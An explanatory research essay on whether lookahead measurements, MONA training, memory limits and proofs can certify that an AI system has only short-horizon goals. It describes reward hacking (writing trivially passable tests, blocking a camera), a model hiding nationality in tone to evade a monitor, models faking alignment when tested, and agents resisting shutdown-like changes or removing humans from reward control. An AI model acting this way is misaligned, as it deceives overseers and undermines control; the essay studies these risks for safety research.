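Suppose that 80% of systems with distant goals show deep lookahead, and 60% of systems with only near goals do too. If the chance that a system has distant goals was 50% beforehand, finding deep lookahead would raise it to 57%, and finding only shallow lookahead would lower it to 33%. Nobody knows the real percentages. Value functions make shallow lookahead more common among systems with distant goals, while puzzles and forecasting make deep lookahead more common among systems with only near goals. Both effects bring the two percentages closer together, and if they were equal, measuring lookahead would not change the estimate at all.

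Deep lookahead is better evidence of ability than of distant goals. A network that can look ten steps ahead in its activations probably has a useful model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. If it had a target that far away, it could find the first step towards it without writing down a plan. To show that it has a goal at that distance, researchers would need to find that it consistently uses its lookahead to bring about one kind of outcome, including when familiar rules of thumb would lead elsewhere.

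The experiments on Leela, the Sokoban agents and language models measured lookahead but not goal horizon, so they can't show how closely the two are related. Laidlaw and colleagues compare how far away the rewards are with how much search is needed to learn, but both are features of environments rather than of trained networks.

A more direct experiment would be to train networks of the same design with several discount factors, on mazes that require different amounts of lookahead. Patching would measure each network's used depth. Moving a large reward further away until the agent stopped heading for it would measure its goal horizon. If used depth followed the discount factor even when the mazes required the same lookahead, it would be a useful sign of how far the goals reach. If used depth depended only on how much lookahead the mazes required, it would be almost no evidence of how far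 the goals reach.

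## Whether a lookahead measurement can certify short-horizon goals

Some researchers think long-range planning would make a very capable AI system hard to control. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, consider an agent that learns by reinforcement and plans over long periods far better than people do. If people might one day withhold its reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. The same worry applies to long-term planning agents in general, systems designed to prefer whichever plan better serves a goal over a long period. Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests would reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents, so they propose that developers should not be allowed to build such agents.

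Under such a rule, a developer would want to prove that its system isn't one of these agents. Other researchers hope to build "myopic" systems, which care only about near outcomes. *Non-myopia stories* calls a model myopic if it cares only about what happens in the current training episode. *Open Problems with Myopia* explains that such systems are appealing partly because deception can mean giving up reward now for more reward later. A myopic system would seem to have no reason to make that trade, but the post describes several ways that limiting a system's time horizon fails to rule out deception.

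Both groups would benefit from a measurement that certified short-horizon goals. Lookahead measurements currently can't do this, and better probes would solve only part of the problem.

### What the certificate would have to claim

Suppose a company wants to certify that its complaints agent has no goals that extend more than an hour ahead. Let x and x′ be two situations in which every available action has the same outcomes for the next hour, and which differ only in what happens after that. The certificate has to claim that

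|P(a | x) − P(a | x′)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every such pair in a stated range of inputs, where ε is a small tolerance. For example, the agent may be able to close a complaint or pass it to a manager. In one version of the input, the company will audit closed complaints next year, and in the other it won't. An agent with a one-hour horizon should close the complaint equally often in both.

A program can forecast without violating this condition. A program that adjudicates unfinished chess games may have to give different verdicts on two games that differ only after twenty plies. But whether each verdict is correct matters as soon as the program gives it, so the two situations already differ in their near outcomes and the condition doesn't apply.

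The equation covers only what the system learns from its input, but the patient corridor agent follows a value stored in training. If someone secretly removed the distant reward, the agent would set off anyway, and comparing the situations with and without the reward would show no difference. The certificate therefore needs a second clause stating that the system doesn't give up near outcomes for later ones it learned about in training.

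A certification of short-horizon goals also has to define the system it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools and surrounding program. They also wanted to know which teams would use the model, for what purposes, and how long the argument would remain valid.

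A complete claim about the complaints agent might cover conversations of up to 50 messages, using a named version of the model, its notes file and its three tools. The claim would apply only until someone changed the model, the notes file or any of the tools.

Even a correct certificate that a system has only short-horizon goals wouldn't limit how much harm the system could do or how long the harm would last. The reviewers question whether severe harm requires stealth, citing a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. These failures didn't require a long-range plan either.

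### Lower limits and upper limits

Probes and patching give lower limits on how far ahead a network looks. If altering Leela's representation of a move two plies ahead changes its choice, Leela is using a lookahead of at least two plies in that position. If altering a move eight plies ahead changes nothing, the network may not be using that move, or the researcher may have altered the wrong activations. A certificate needs an upper limit, which requires ruling out every greater depth on every input in the range.

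Random testing can limit how often exceptions occur. Suppose a system shows forbidden behaviour on a fraction p of inputs, and researchers test n inputs without seeing it. They can be 95% confident that p is below the value that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is about 3/n. With 10,000 clean tests, the behaviour could still occur on 0.03% of inputs. A system that makes a million choices a day could then make 300 of the forbidden kind every day.

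A network's design sometimes limits how far ahead it can look, as when information can cross only one link of a graph per repetition. The transformers in most language models have no such restriction. Failing a star-graph test doesn't establish an upper limit either, since GPT-5.4 got two steps deeper when given a few solved examples.

### What the measurements miss

The 3/n rule applies only if researchers draw the test inputs at random from those the system will meet. But a system might act to bring about a distant outcome only in rare circumstances that the tests miss, such as when a message mentions that the company plans to replace the system. Researchers could reduce this risk by sampling from real use and by searching for inputs that increase the measured depth. The developer could also restrict what the system accepts, which is easier for a program that routes parcels than for a general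 chatbot.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences about time inside Qwen3-4B. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters in the activations, but the clusters lay along a curve, and the direction that encoded them changed with position in the prompt. A linear probe trained at one position could easily miss the same information at another. Probes were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but steering worked best four to seven layers earlier and only weakly at layer 26. The layer where a preference is easiest to read may therefore be a poor place to test whether it affects the model's behavior.

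Testing the tools on networks whose lookahead depth is known would also help. If the tools underestimated the depth in 5 of 100 such networks, that would give a rough error rate, but only for the kinds of lookahead that someone thought to include in the test.

**Goals carried by learned values.** Even a perfect upper limit on lookahead would not reveal a distant goal stored as a value, like the corridor agent's. To detect such a goal, researchers could read the values of successive states. They could also retrain copies of the network with the distant reward moved or removed. If the copies behaved differently even though the near rewards were the same, the distant reward must have shaped the original's choices.

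A certificate based on a lookahead measurement can go out of date. Further training can teach a network to look further ahead, and a language model can extend its reach by writing out its steps. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case raise a similar problem with the abilities it assumes Gemini lacks. Some of those abilities make a product more useful, so the developer will be working to add them. To keep a certificate up to date, researchers would have to repeat the measurements after every change and apply them to the whole agent, including its notes. A fixed limit on the number of calls to the model would make this easier.

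**Differences between testing and use.** *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. Cohen made a related argument on the Center for AI Policy podcast, saying that researchers might for years trick agents into revealing their aims, until one recognised the test and pretended to be aligned. Measuring activations helps somewhat, because researchers can take the same measurements during deployment and compare them with the test results. If lookahead is consistently deeper in deployment, the test results don't apply there. If the two match, the evidence is better, but the situation that would trigger a distant goal may not have come up yet.

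### Training on near rewards only

Developers can try to limit a network's horizon during training instead of measuring it afterward. The best-developed method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

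Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to high total reward, including rewards many steps later. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s. The second term, r_A, is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to judge without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can therefore learn to take sensible first steps in a long task, but only steps whose value the overseer can recognise in advance.

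In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another when its code passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than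 for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

The remaining experiment used a small grid where the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score twice. Here the researchers could vary the horizon, the number of steps of future reward that training took into account. With a horizon of one step, the agent did the task as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

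*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the released data for a neural-network version of this task. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent cheated in 0.0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

Those results relied on a perfect overseer. When Heath used approval learned from examples, the best version never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training.

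MONA's protection also depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as approval. The model learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned.

Even when MONA works, an agent won't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer can't see its merit. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to top players. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. The researchers don't recommend it for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

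Unlike a probe, MONA comes with a proof that the training objective gives the agent an incentive, when it chooses an action, to influence its present reward and approval but no later ones. The length of the horizon is a setting in the training code, so an auditor can check it as a programmer can check the depth setting of a chess program. The proof covers only what training rewards, though, and Farquhar and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee how the trained agent will behave.

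### Why near rewards don't settle the goal

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which concerns the rewards, from myopic cognition, which concerns what the trained system cares about. A delivery robot that earns a reward each evening if its battery is full might learn to want a full battery that night, or to want one every night from then on. Both goals could produce the same behaviour throughout training, but only the second would give the robot a reason to resist someone who planned to remove the charger next week.

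Goals can also come from stages of training other than reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a "character", it may carry out multi-step reward hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage. Before it receives any rewards, a language model also learns from large amounts of text written by people with long-term plans.

Near rewards can even produce far-sighted behaviour without any distant goal inside the network. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

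| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, but cooperating earns one point more on the next turn. With a discount factor of zero, only the present reward counts, so the agent should defect, and it did under a standard learning method.

The researchers then trained several agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many agents learned to cooperate, especially in large groups. Each agent still learned only from its present reward, but those that cooperated earned more over time and so were more likely to be copied.

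The agent in this experiment was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. It couldn't represent a future move, so a perfect lookahead measurement would give zero. Yet it regularly gave up immediate reward for more on the next turn.

Another common method, Q-learning, failed without any copying. It keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, or defected after defecting, which earns −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

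Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented this in the runs that copied agents by rotating the agents among several copies of the game, so that one agent's cooperation benefited the next. The same method didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender. So to certify a system by its training, an auditor would have to examine every process that selected it, including how the developer chose which version to keep.

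### Limits on memory and episode length

A developer can also limit how long a system runs. In the podcast interview, Cohen described a design called Boxed Myopic AI, in which an agent spends each episode talking to a person in a sealed room and receives rewards only until the episode ends. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent might understand how its advice would affect the rest of the world, but nothing that happened outside could change its reward. Cohen conceded that the agent would be inconvenient for many uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

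This arrangement limits the reward physically, which makes it easier to inspect than a goal. It still depends on the agent caring only about the current episode's reward, and the delivery robot shows how that can fail.

Shortening an agent's runs and erasing its notes are easier ways to apply the same idea. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, which officials could check more easily than an agent's aims. Erasing an agent's memory makes it harder for the agent to continue a project from one run to the next, but the agent can still take a single action for the sake of a distant result, or leave information in a file or email that a later run will read.

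### Offering a choice between now and later

Researchers can also ask a system to choose between a near reward and a later one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a test that offered language models $1,000 now or a different amount after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, a pattern also common in people. In its simplest form, this curve gives a reward r after t days a present value of

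V = r / (1 + kt)

A reward loses half its value after 1/k days, so a larger k means less patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a k of about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models they tested. A reward therefore loses half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models.

Another of their tests suggests that such answers don't always reflect a stable preference. They offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the $20,000 could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because it was following the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time.

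In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), agents based on eight older models could take one point at any of 20 steps or wait until the end for two. They waited in more than four fifths of 84,540 runs. When agents took the single point, those told to act as children most often cited craving, while those told to act as seniors mostly weighed costs and benefits. Because the stated reasons depended on the role, results for one set of instructions may not apply to another.

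These tests address the goal horizon more directly than lookahead measurements do, but they don't provide an upper limit on it either. If a model takes the early money, its goals may not involve money. A model that waits may be giving the answer a sensible adviser would give, since it never receives the reward. The tests would be more informative if they used trade-offs from the system's actual work, such as finishing a job today or leaving part of it undone to get more computing time next week.

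### Proofs for small networks

Only a proof can cover every input in a range. Suppose a small network chooses between a near reward and a far one of size f, which lies between 0 and 10. One of its units computes u = max(0, f − 4), and the network takes the near reward whenever

d = 3 − 0.2u

is positive. Since u can only lie between 0 and 6, d lies between 1.8 and 3. The network therefore always takes the near reward, and nobody has to test a single input. If the weight were 0.6 instead of 0.2, d could fall to −0.6, and the network would choose the far reward when it was large enough.

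A computer can carry such ranges through many layers. But the simplest method treats units as if they varied independently, so the ranges widen at each layer and may soon be too wide to rule out either choice. Checking every input separately quickly becomes impractical. An 8 by 8 board on which each square is either a wall or open has 2^64 possible layouts, and checking a million per second would take about 580,000 years.

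Stating what the proof should establish is also hard for language models. The range of f is easy to write down, but nobody has a mathematical description of all pairs of messages that differ only in what they imply about events after Friday. A proof about inputs also would not cover values stored in training, unless it included how the network got its weights.

### Using the measurements anyway

A lower limit on how far ahead a model looks is enough to justify a warning. Suppose a developer says that a model for answering short billing questions plans no more than one sentence ahead, but patching shows that it uses representations of events 40 messages later. The developer's claim is then false, even if many other inputs remain untested. The result wouldn't prove that the model has distant goals, but it would be a good reason to find out what the lookahead is for before releasing the model.

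Comparing versions of the same model is also easier than measuring absolute depth. If researchers use the same inputs, baselines and thresholds for both, many errors will affect the two results in similar ways. A rise from 4 steps to 9 after a month of reinforcement learning would be informative even if neither number were exact. Researchers would have to train new probes on the new version, because a change in how it stores information could otherwise look like a loss of depth. Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to collect three kinds of internal evidence: linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons before and after training.

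Such results could form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic evidence, which comes from inside a model, as one of seven types that a safety case can use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also supports using interpretability in safety cases, but says that goals can't be inspected directly and that researchers still need concrete definitions and measures of them.

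Evaluators still mainly study models' behaviour. Google DeepMind's scheming case relies heavily on tests of what the model can do, and its reviewers couldn't establish whether the company had used the case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found that independent evaluators don't routinely get the access to weights and activations that would be needed for many of the required claims. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that companies building products on leading models can't fill the gap, because the developers don't provide safety cases for the models themselves.

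Some evidence suggests that access to a model's internals would help. Seth and Sankarapu cite an exercise in which teams searched for a hidden objective that others had trained into a model. Teams with interpretability tools clearly did better than a team without access to the model's data. They also cite linear probes that caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Neither result concerns how far ahead a goal reaches. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and recommend interpretability as one safeguard among several.

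For the complaints agent, a reasonable argument might combine four pieces of evidence:

- training records show that no reward depended on anything after the end of a conversation
- the program erases the agent's notes when the conversation ends
- in tests based on real complaints, the agent doesn't sacrifice the present customer's case for a later benefit
- its used depth on those complaints is no greater than in the previous version

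The last item is weak evidence of a short horizon by itself, but it can expose a problem with the others. If used depth doubled while the rewards, notes and conversations stayed the same, the developer would have to explain why. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend that such a case state in advance which observations would invalidate it, and an unexplained jump in lookahead could be one of them.
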